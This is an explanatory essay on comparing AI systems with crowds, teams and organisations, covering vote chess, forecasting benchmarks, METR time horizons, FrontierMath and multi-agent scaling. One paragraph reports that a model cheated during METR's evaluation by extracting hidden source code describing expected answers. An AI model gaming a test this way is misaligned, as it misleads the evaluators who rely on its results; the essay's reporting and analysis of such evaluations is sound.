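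A vote among mostly weak players can still produce good chess because bad votes scatter, a reader argues in the comments on Nielsen's essay *Kasparov versus the World*. The reader was answering a man who voted in the 1999 game and had expected a heavy defeat, since most voters were far weaker than the advisers and could hardly judge between them. Suppose 5,000 people vote in a position with 30 legal moves. If half of them choose at random, each move gets about 83 of their votes. If the other half split evenly between two sensible moves, each of those gets another 1,250, and one of them wins easily. Microsoft reported that 2.4% of the votes on one turn were for illegal moves, and this did no harm.

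Bad votes are dangerous when many voters make the same mistake. On move five of the 2025 game, 35% of the crowd voted for a tempting bishop move that would have lost a piece. The move led the early voting until a big effort in the team's discussion turned the vote around. It fell short by only 700 votes, in a game that averaged about 16,000 votes per move. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, describes the episode in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, writing as Fischwitsch. The coaches also spent several moves campaigning against a particular pawn push, with analysis and memes, but the crowd played it on move 12. Carlsen was happy when he first saw the push, and only later realised that it was a good move.

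Voters who choose one move at a time also have trouble following a plan. If two plans are about equally popular, the crowd may play a move from one and then a move from the other, and complete neither. The 1999 team solved this largely through Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of its four advisers. She read the public forum, corresponded with stronger players and published an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves with the best reply to each. People could see which ideas had already failed and work on the others. From move 10 to move 50, the crowd played her recommendation every time, even when the other three advisers disagreed.

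Far fewer than 58,000 people were therefore doing the thinking. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that about 5,000 people voted on a typical move, that 90–95% of them saw only the advisers' suggestions, and that 10 to 20 people did the core of the unofficial analysis. This arrangement also exposed the crowd to Krush's mistakes. On move 54 she recommended a pawn move that lost by force. Another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had suggested a queen move that would have kept the draw, but the crowd followed Krush.

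Nielsen compares the 1999 game with an earlier one in which another world champion, Anatoly Karpov, easily beat a crowd that coordinated much less. The comparison supports his view that coordination made the difference, but it covers only two games, with different champions. The voting system was also weak, as one member of the 1999 team showed that he could supply 5% of the votes for a move by himself.

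### How strong the crowds were

The 2025 draw gave each side a score of 0.5, which corresponds to equal ratings, but a much weaker crowd could easily have drawn one game against Carlsen. A crowd rated 400 points below him would have an expected score of 0.09. If it never won, that score would come entirely from draws, so it would draw about 18% of its games. Measuring the rating gap to within 50 points would take roughly 120 games, which would last about fifteen years at the pace of this one.

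Adding the other four crowd games helps a little. The champion won each of them: Karpov in 1996, Kasparov in 1999, Carlsen in a televised game against Norway in 2014, and Viswanathan Anand against nearly 70,000 people in 2024. This count leaves out a crowd's draw with Carlsen when he was 11, which TarjeiJS mentions, because he was not yet a champion. The crowds therefore scored half a point from five games, or 10%, which corresponds to a deficit of about 380 rating points. One more draw would have reduced the deficit to about 240. The five crowds had different sizes, advisers and time limits, so the average may not describe any of them.

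The moves are better evidence of the crowds' strength than the results. According to Marko and Haworth, the 1999 crowd probably still had a draw at move 54 against the highest-rated player in the world. The Week in Chess judged in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) that the 2025 team played solidly and accurately and that Carlsen couldn't exploit a small edge. A fair guess is that both crowds played like a strong grandmaster, perhaps one rated between 2,500 and 2,800. That is far above a typical voter and better than the organisers expected. Chess.com had predicted in *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World Match* that Carlsen would almost definitely win, "by a wide margin".

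This guess holds only for slow chess. One of Nielsen's readers, an experienced player, reports that he struggles in games with one move per day against people rated 1,000 points below him. At normal speed the formula gives him an expected score of 99.7% against them, but with a day per move they can look up openings and try out moves on a board. A strong player's lead therefore depends on how much time the other side has, as Ngo's *t* does, and Kasparov's advantage over the crowd presumably shrank in the same way.

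The same reader doubts that the crowd mattered much. He would bet on three grandmasters rated 2,500 to beat Kasparov at this pace if they analysed together, so he thinks Krush and a few strong helpers explain the whole result. Nielsen replies that Krush credited many people with useful ideas. Both could be partly right, since a player may need only a few good suggestions from strangers in a long game. We can't tell how much the crowd contributed because the advisers never played without it.

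Engines make the results harder still to interpret. In 1999 both sides used them, and Kasparov also had other strong players to advise him and could read the crowd's forum. In 2025, Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* banned engines, and the site's help page, *What are the site's policies?*, allows only databases of openings in vote chess, which are useless from a semi-random position. But nobody could check whether all 143,000 people obeyed the ban. The near-disaster on move five suggests that most voters were not using an engine, although a few influential posters with engines would have been enough to raise the crowd's level of play.

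### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters give probabilities, so one can't simply mark their answers right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, define as

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if she wins and 0.8² = 0.64 if she loses. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

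Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose you believe an event has a 70% chance. If you say so, you expect to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% worsens your expected score to 0.30, and retreating to 50% worsens it to 0.25. If the chance really is 70%, even the most intelligent forecaster imaginable can't expect to score below 0.21.

Ratios between Brier scores are misleading because they depend on the baseline from which the scores are measured. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, compares a score of 0.039 for elite forecasters with 0.059 for the best AI system and says that the AI's error is about 50% larger. If 0.03 of each score were unavoidable (an invented figure), the avoidable error would be 0.009 for the forecasters and 0.029 for the AI, more than three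 times as large. Measured as an improvement on always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25, the forecasters gain 0.211 and the AI 0.191, a difference of about 10%. The absolute difference is 0.020 in all three comparisons.

### How the Good Judgment Project combined forecasts

Good Judgment grew out of the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project entered a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. It recruited thousands of volunteers, named the most accurate each year "superforecasters" and put them in teams.

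Mellers and colleagues later found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Days, unlike Brier scores, can be compared as ratios, so superforecasters could forecast five times as far ahead with equal reliability, at least on questions of this kind.

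The project's best forecasts came from combining individual forecasts. These aggregates beat the typical forecaster, as the averaging identity implies, and also beat the simple average of all forecasters. They did so by giving more weight to people with good records and then moving the result towards 0% or 100%.

The second step can improve the crowd's forecast when its members have different evidence. Suppose two people start from even odds, study entirely separate evidence, and each arrive at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is still 70%, but someone who had seen all the evidence would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, about 84%. If the event happens, this improves the score from 0.09 to 0.024. If the two people had instead read the same newspaper article, 70% would be the right answer and 84% would be overconfident. The crowd's accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the rule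 for combining forecasts fits how much evidence the members share.

### AI systems against superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems and people about events that have not happened yet, so that nobody can look up the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates others from databases of things like share prices. Lee and colleagues give these scores from the first human round, in 2024:

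| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B | Above 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.122 |
| Members of the public, median forecast | 0.121 |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 0.096 |

The best model of 2024 performed as well as a crowd of ordinary people, and probably much better than its average member. It still performed well below the superforecasters.

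By July 2026 that gap had closed or nearly closed. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap. As recently as April, Good Judgment had reported that superforecasters were ahead in every category.

The comparison's main weakness is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems now answer different ones. ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Some superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that with many AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. If 20 independent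 entries each had a 10% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the argument.

Prediction markets are a useful third competitor because their prices combine many people's views. *The copier line* calculates what a forecaster would score by copying the market price on ForecastBench's market questions. On the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, the copier scores 70.93. Superforecasters score 4.67 points more than the copier, and Cassi, the best AI system, scores 5.67 more. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries, so the leads of Cassi and the superforecasters are uncertain.

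Comparing one AI system with the median of a superforecaster crowd may also be unfair. A reader of the institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. This objection is weaker now because the best systems often combine several models. Hindustan Times describes systems in which models from different companies research parts of a question and debate the answer.

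The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests where people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the comparison doesn't rely on old human scores. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI would pass the site's whole community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. An AI system came third in its spring Cup. In the summer Cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants.

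The Cup's winner has beaten every other entrant, but not necessarily the entrants' combined forecast or a team of professionals. Luck also matters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noisier forecaster beats a perfect one over 50 questions 24% of the time. Three AI systems in the top five are therefore better evidence of AI skill than one in first place. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such results more like exhibitions than stringent head-to-head competitions, even though its author works with the company that came third in the spring. AI systems are now at least close to the best human forecasters on these questions, but there is no good evidence yet that they are far above them.

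### Ceilings, moving scales and other questions

AIs may never score far above the best human forecasters on this scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers whether people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films' box-office takings. The essay's author replies that leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, for instance with salary caps, so small gains there may reflect a lot of skill. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. If it does not, a superintelligence and a good team of superforecasters would get nearly the same score, so the score would be useless for telling them apart. Chess has a ceiling too, since nobody can do better than perfect play.

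The scale can also change. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' index on ForecastBench fell by 4.7 points in four months because the index's reference point had risen. Their adjusted score had not changed since July 2024. As with IQ, a difference between index values from different months may come from rescaling.

A machine's distance from humans in one contest need not carry over to another. A chess engine rated hundreds of points above Carlsen cannot forecast an election. Even within forecasting, most contest questions are about whether something will happen, while a government usually wants to know what would happen if it adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute thought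 AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, but would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

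## Tests of AI systems against individuals and groups

Comparing a machine with "an average smart person" requires deciding whose results to average. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of PhD-level science questions on which specialists average about 70% and the best AI models score 85–88%. The models' lead over specialists is modest, but they would presumably be much further ahead of a random adult.

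### Who counts as human

People who build AI tests often recruit whoever is easiest to find for the human baseline, such as students, colleagues or online workers. An AI system that does worse than a group of students may still do better than the average adult.

A large sample can still be unrepresentative. Nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries took the ICAR, a free set of reasoning puzzles, but their average age was 26, most were students, and about three quarters lived in the United States. We can't infer much from their scores about how older people in other countries would do.

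Even a perfect sample would give a score on only one test. If people average 70% on one test and 30% on a harder one, a machine that scores 80% on the first and 40% on the second leads by ten points on both, but the scores don't show whether the two leads reflect equal differences in ability.

### Levels set by the world's population

Romero and colleagues want to replace such scores with levels that mean the same thing on every test. They start with questions that many people have already answered, mostly in school assessments and reasoning tests. One question gives a formula linking a walker's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and asks how fast a man with a pace of 0.80 metres is walking. Of the 15-year-olds who took it, 19% got it right.

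The next step is to describe what each question demands, using the 18 scales from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and modelling other people's minds. Each has a written rubric with examples for levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and a language model applies the rubrics to each question. The walking question would score higher on quantitative reasoning than on modelling minds.

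A language model then estimates how many people in the whole world would answer correctly. It receives the question, the correct answer, the sample's success rate and a description of the sample, and has to allow for things like age, schooling, illness and forgetting. If it estimates a share *p* of the world population, the question's level is

L = −log_B(p)

With a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. If an estimated 5% of people could answer the walking question (an invented figure), its level would be 1.3.

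Zhou and colleagues designed their rubrics so that each level would be roughly ten times as rare as the one below. Romero and colleagues test this for each ability by taking the questions on which that ability is the hardest demand and calculating how much rarer success becomes each time the rubric level rises by one. That factor is the ability's own *B*. The table shows what it would mean for a question that 20% of people can answer.

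| Ability | *B* | One level up | Two levels up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | 1.2% | 0.07% |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 11% | 6.6% |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 16% | 13% |

A machine one level better than you at knowledge can answer questions that about a fifth as many people can answer. One level in spatial reasoning is a much smaller step. Averaging a machine's levels across abilities without correcting for this difference would treat the two steps as equal.

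These levels measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, much as Elo ratings do with odds. With a base of 10, one person in a hundred succeeds at level 2 and one in ten thousand at level 4. Romero and colleagues call this a ratio scale. It does have a natural zero, the point where everybody succeeds, but level 4 is not twice as much ability as level 2.

The low figure for quantitative reasoning is hard to believe. It implies that going up five levels makes success only 16 times as rare, although nearly everyone should fail at the top of a scale for mathematical reasoning. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, so guessing may keep the success rate up even on hard questions. School tests also contain few very hard questions. For modelling other minds, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, which Romero and colleagues attribute to too few questions at the higher levels.

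### Where almost nobody succeeds

No one has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues check the language models on a smaller problem. They give a model the success rate of one group, such as the older test-takers, and ask it to predict the rate for the whole sample. On the ICAR, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that the whole sample had the same success rate as the group would be off by about 7.

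On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the models' predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the simple assumption. The models were also worse than the simple assumption at ranking the questions by difficulty. Their accuracy varied by country, which is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the whole world. Their predictions were moderately good for countries such as the United States and Ireland, but had almost no relation to the actual results for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

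These checks provide very little evidence about the questions that few people can answer, which matter most for measuring superintelligence. An error of three percentage points hardly matters if half of all people can answer a question. But if the true figure is 0.01% and the model estimates 0.1%, an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point moves the question by a whole level on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

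The size of the human population also limits the scale. With a base of 10, a question that only one person in eight billion can answer is at level 9.9. The limit is about level 14 at the base for knowledge and below level 7 at the base for volume. If nobody can answer, *p* is zero and the level is infinite. Reading level 12 as "one person in a trillion", which would make sense on Bostrom's MegaEarth, would require guessing how ability is distributed among people who do not exist.

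The rubrics from Zhou and colleagues don't have this limit. They describe what a task requires rather than how many people can do it, so a harder task can always get a higher number. But human success rates give the steps their common size, and there are no such rates above the level of the best human. A machine at level 12 would rank above one at level 11, but nobody could say by how much.

Groups cause a further problem because the scale counts individuals. A problem that ten specialists can solve together but no one can solve alone has an infinite level, the same as a problem that all of humanity couldn't solve together. The scale therefore can't distinguish any of the baselines between the best individual and all of humanity.

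Measuring each ability separately is a better way to show where a machine is weak than taking an average, which can hide the weakness. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, facing a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure because the task needs level 4 on the second ability and the system has only level 2.

### Difficulty in hours of human work

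Zhou and colleagues' volume scale rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need for a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, bases its best-known measure entirely on human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

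METR pays people to do each task as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as a four-hour task. METR then runs the AI system on all the tasks and fits a curve that predicts its success rate from task length. If the curve predicts 80% success on one-hour tasks and 50% on four-hour tasks, the system's 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours.

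The time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system works for four hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that AI agents (systems that can take actions, such as running code, over many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

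METR describes its human baseline unusually well. The participants are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and they generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI. But they are new to the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and expects that someone who already knew the code would be faster.

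The horizon resembles Ngo's *t* but differs in two ways. First, Ngo requires a system to outperform most experts, while METR checks only whether it completes the task. Because METR leaves failed human attempts out of the average time, a machine that succeeds half the time might be better or worse than the typical professional. Second, METR compares the machine with one person at a time. It also excludes tasks that split easily, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise anyone could lengthen a horizon by combining short tasks. With these rules, even a very long horizon doesn't show how many people working together the machine could outperform.

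Doubling a time horizon from six hours to twelve doubles only the length of the tasks, most of which involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these horizons, though their lengths differed, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

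### Readings beyond the longest tasks

In the original 2025 paper, the best models had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least sixteen hours, but warned that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

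The test has too few long tasks. The original set ranged from one second to sixteen hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Estimating the task length at which a system fails half the time requires many tasks that it fails. If it succeeds at nearly every task, a horizon of twenty hours fits the results about as well as one of two hundred.

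Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, though METR says the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error.

Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. METR (2026) started the same evaluation on GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Extracting hidden code would disqualify a person from a timed test, but it is also a skill that a security company might pay for.

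By September, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it was using five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model quickly. METR was asking not only how long a task the model could do but also whether it would dramatically speed up research at its developer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

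### The same tasks inside a company

OpenAI has published figures on how its own researchers use agents. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) states that OpenAI's agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own.

| Time a person would need | Agents succeeded, March 2026 | Agents succeeded, latest figure |
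|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Interpreted the same way as METR's curve, these figures put the 50% horizon at no more than a few hours, months after METR had measured at least sixteen hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do. He argues that researchers choose clean tasks because they need automatic scoring, while real work is messy.

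He is right about the gap, and METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. But part of the gap may come from using different people as the human baseline. If an OpenAI engineer needs two hours for a job that would take a newcomer six, OpenAI would count it as a two-hour task and METR as a six-hour task. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder ones, the success rate understates the progress.

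The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models, so a single horizon for "research" describes neither task well.

### A score that stops where people do

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, so the human baseline is 100%. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%.

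Six months later, as the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, well below people, with the standard software that connects models to the test. It scored 99.9%, level with people, with different software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

Neither score could have shown that a system was better than people, because a vastly better system would also get about 100%. The test is good for finding things that people can do and machines can't. The human score of 100% means that people can solve every puzzle, but not necessarily that each person can, so the baseline may be closer to a group's best result than to an individual's score.

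### Teams as the baseline

The clearest comparison of an AI system with human teams comes from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, invited about forty subject experts and strong mathematics students to a contest, which it described in *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025). Eight teams of four or five people had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems.

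| Who was working | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average human team | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 22% |
| All eight teams, counting a problem if any team solved it | 35% |

The AI system solved five of the 23 problems (22%), while the average team solved between four and five (19%), so one lucky answer could have reversed the order. The eight teams combined solved eight problems, clearly more than the AI system.

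In Ngo's terms, o4-mini was roughly level with five people working for four and a half hours and behind forty. This probably overstates its relative performance, because the forty people worked in separate teams on the same problems without talking to each other. A single group of forty could have given each problem to the members who knew the most about it. Giving them a week would also have helped, and might have helped more.

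AI scores then rose quickly. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best system solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026. This score can't be compared with the teams' 35%, because their contest took place before Tier 4 came out and they have no score on those problems. Tier 4 also has a ceiling, as ARC-AGI-3 does, though a much higher one, so it can barely distinguish between systems that solve nearly every problem.

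Of the AI tests described in this section, only Epoch's contest scored people in teams. The forecasting contests include human crowds, but they combine people's separate guesses, and the forecasters rarely work on a problem together. Cost is surely one reason team tests are rare. Epoch's contest took about 180 person-hours. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with a large organisation, and their 30,000 experts working for ten years would need more than three million times as many hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the human side of that test would cost $60 billion.

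A cheaper method is to ask an organisation's members how much an AI system is worth to it. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their AI agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members, or 30% of its computing power. Someone who would give up 40% of the team thinks that six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without, so each person with agents does the work of at least about 1.7 people without them. These are opinions from people whose employer sells the agents, but unlike test scores, they reflect how useful the agents are to a group that already has people, computers and shared knowledge.

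According to the same report, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If that work adds about as much as 0.7 of a person, one eight-hour day of agent work adds about an eighth of a person's day. This estimate is very rough because it combines a survey with usage records, but it suggests that an agent should not be counted as equal to a human colleague.

### Whether many agents outperform one

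Organisations grow by adding people, and an AI developer can add copies of a model far more easily. Researchers can test directly whether this helps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave each team roughly the same total computing as a single agent, so that it could not do better merely by using more.

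The teams had four structures. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has both a leader and some discussion between members.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
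|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so the best team at financial analysis succeeded on about 63% of the tasks. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average effect was −0.3%.

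The two extremes differ in how well the task divides among agents. To study a merger, one agent can read the news while another goes through the company's official filings and a third looks at its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent looks up a recipe, puts the materials in place and makes the object. When a team split this work, one agent looked up the recipe and another checked the supplies, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

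The two sets of tasks have almost the same complexity scores in Kim and colleagues' paper, 0.41 and 0.42, but they differ in whether the work can be split. Amdahl's law would suggest a contrast like this, because extra workers don't help with sequential steps. It doesn't explain why these teams did much worse than a single agent. One reason is that the members shared a fixed budget, so each had less room to reason. The independent teams, whose success rate fell by 70%, exchanged no messages, so no agent could correct another's mistakes. The other three kinds of team, whose success rates fell by 39–50%, used part of their budget on coordination.

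A single agent took about 7 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues fit the number of turns for a team of *n* agents with

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

so that doubling a large team makes the number of turns about 3.3 times as high. Ten agents would need about 157 turns. The average budget was 4,800 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That gives a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a team of ten about 31, hardly enough for a sentence or two of thought. The exponent here applies to the cost of coordination, not to what the team produces, so a figure above 1 is bad news.

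This result depends on the fixed budget. Someone who uses ten agents instead of one usually pays for ten times as much computing, so each agent can think as long as the single agent did. The experiment shows how to allocate a given amount of computing, and it does not rule out that a company with a thousand times as much could use a thousand agents well.

The independent teams were also at an unusual disadvantage because the program that joined their outputs neither compared them nor took a vote. Most of the benefit of independent judges comes from comparing their answers or having them vote. Kim and colleagues note that on simpler tests that need only a single answer, voting makes accuracy rise steadily with team size.

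They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule was right in 15 of 16 cases on the two sets of tasks that tested it separately. But the office tasks are an exception, because adding agents helped slightly even though a single agent already succeeded on 63% of them. The statistical term that represents the rule also becomes much less certain once the analysis accounts for all the results coming from only six sets of tasks. If the rule holds, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks, and people will presumably give the teams harder ones.

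Mixing different models did not overcome the limit. In 13 trials on web searches, centralised teams that combined strong and weak models did worse than teams of only strong ones, by an average of 12.6 percentage points. Mixed teams that debated did two points better, though most of that gain seemed to come from the stronger model. These results give little support to the idea that variety beats ability, as it did in Hong and Page's simulation.

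Later work also shows that adding agents can reduce accuracy. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams in which every agent ran on the same model. With large models, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose to a peak and then fell sharply as the team grew, while extra agents did less harm on knowledge tasks. Teams of small models only became less accurate as they grew. An agent apparently has to be fairly capable to make good use of other agents' output.

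Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. Teams using one model did best with seven agents, while those using a stronger model generally did best with fewer. The study leaves open whether much larger groups could develop specialists and layers of management, as human organisations do. Nine agents that have never worked together are more like a group of strangers in a laboratory than a firm.

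The number of agents is also more arbitrary than the number of people, because a developer could describe the same system as one agent or as ten. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to turn a team of agents into one agent that picks from a library of skills, each replacing a team member. The single agent did about as well as the team and used far fewer tokens. This stopped working when the library grew too large, especially if some skills were easy to confuse, but sorting the skills into groups helped. People can't be merged this way, so a fair comparison with a human group should report how much computing the AI system used and how long it took, as well as its number of agents.

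## Records of teams, cities, firms and research fields

Comparing an AI system with a large organisation also requires knowing what large organisations can do. Researchers can't give General Motors or the field of chemistry a five-hour test, so they infer what such groups can do from records of wages, patents, software and inventions.

*SRG 4*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, asks whether gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, would be a reasonable measure of how intelligent human groups have become. GDP covers nearly all paid work, but a country that finds oil gets richer without getting better at solving problems, and a mathematical proof that everyone can use for free adds almost nothing to GDP. All records of output have this problem to some degree, because they mix ability with resources, effort and luck.

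### The scaling exponent

Most studies of these records ask how output changes with the size of the group. They fit the formula

output = a × N^β

where *N* is the number of people, *a* is a constant and β is the scaling exponent. If β is 1, doubling the group doubles the output, and output per head stays the same. If β is 1.15, doubling the group multiplies output by 2^1.15, or 2.22, which is 11% more per head. A group ten times as large produces 41% more per head, and one a hundred times as large produces twice as much. If β is 0.85, doubling the group reduces output per head by about 10%.

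Exponents are easy to misread as percentages. Scientific American's *Bigger Cities Do More with Less* reports that wages and patents per head rise by around 15% when a city's population doubles. A 15% rise would need an exponent of about 1.20, since an exponent of 1.15 gives only 11%.

The exponent also doesn't measure how capable a group is. Two countries could have the same exponent even if people in one produced five times as much as people in the other, because that difference would be in *a*.

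### Cities

The best-known scaling exponents come from *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007), which used data from the United States, Germany and China. In the pattern they proposed, as summarised in *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations*, infrastructure such as road surface grows more slowly than population, household needs such as housing grow in proportion to it, and the results of social interaction, such as income and patents, grow faster. If that is right, people in large cities gain more from interacting with each other. More contact may also spread harmful things, and Bettencourt and colleagues call cities the main source of crime and disease as well as of innovation.

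Later researchers found that the exponents depend on whether a city's boundary is drawn around the built-up area or also includes the surrounding towns from which people commute. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) tried many boundaries in England and Wales and found that most indicators grew in proportion to population whichever one it used. According to *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019), some quantities switch from growing faster than population to growing more slowly when the definition changes. This makes it hard to tell from the exponents whether larger groups do better.

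*Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) argues that estimates of the exponent are also sensitive to the choice of statistical model, because city sizes are very uneven, with a few very large cities and many small towns.

In US cities, the superlinear scaling of income with population is more robust than that of most indicators. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) also analysed US cities and found exponents of 1.04 to 1.11 for income across all the minimum city populations it used. Doubling a city's population is therefore associated with about 3% to 8% more income per head.

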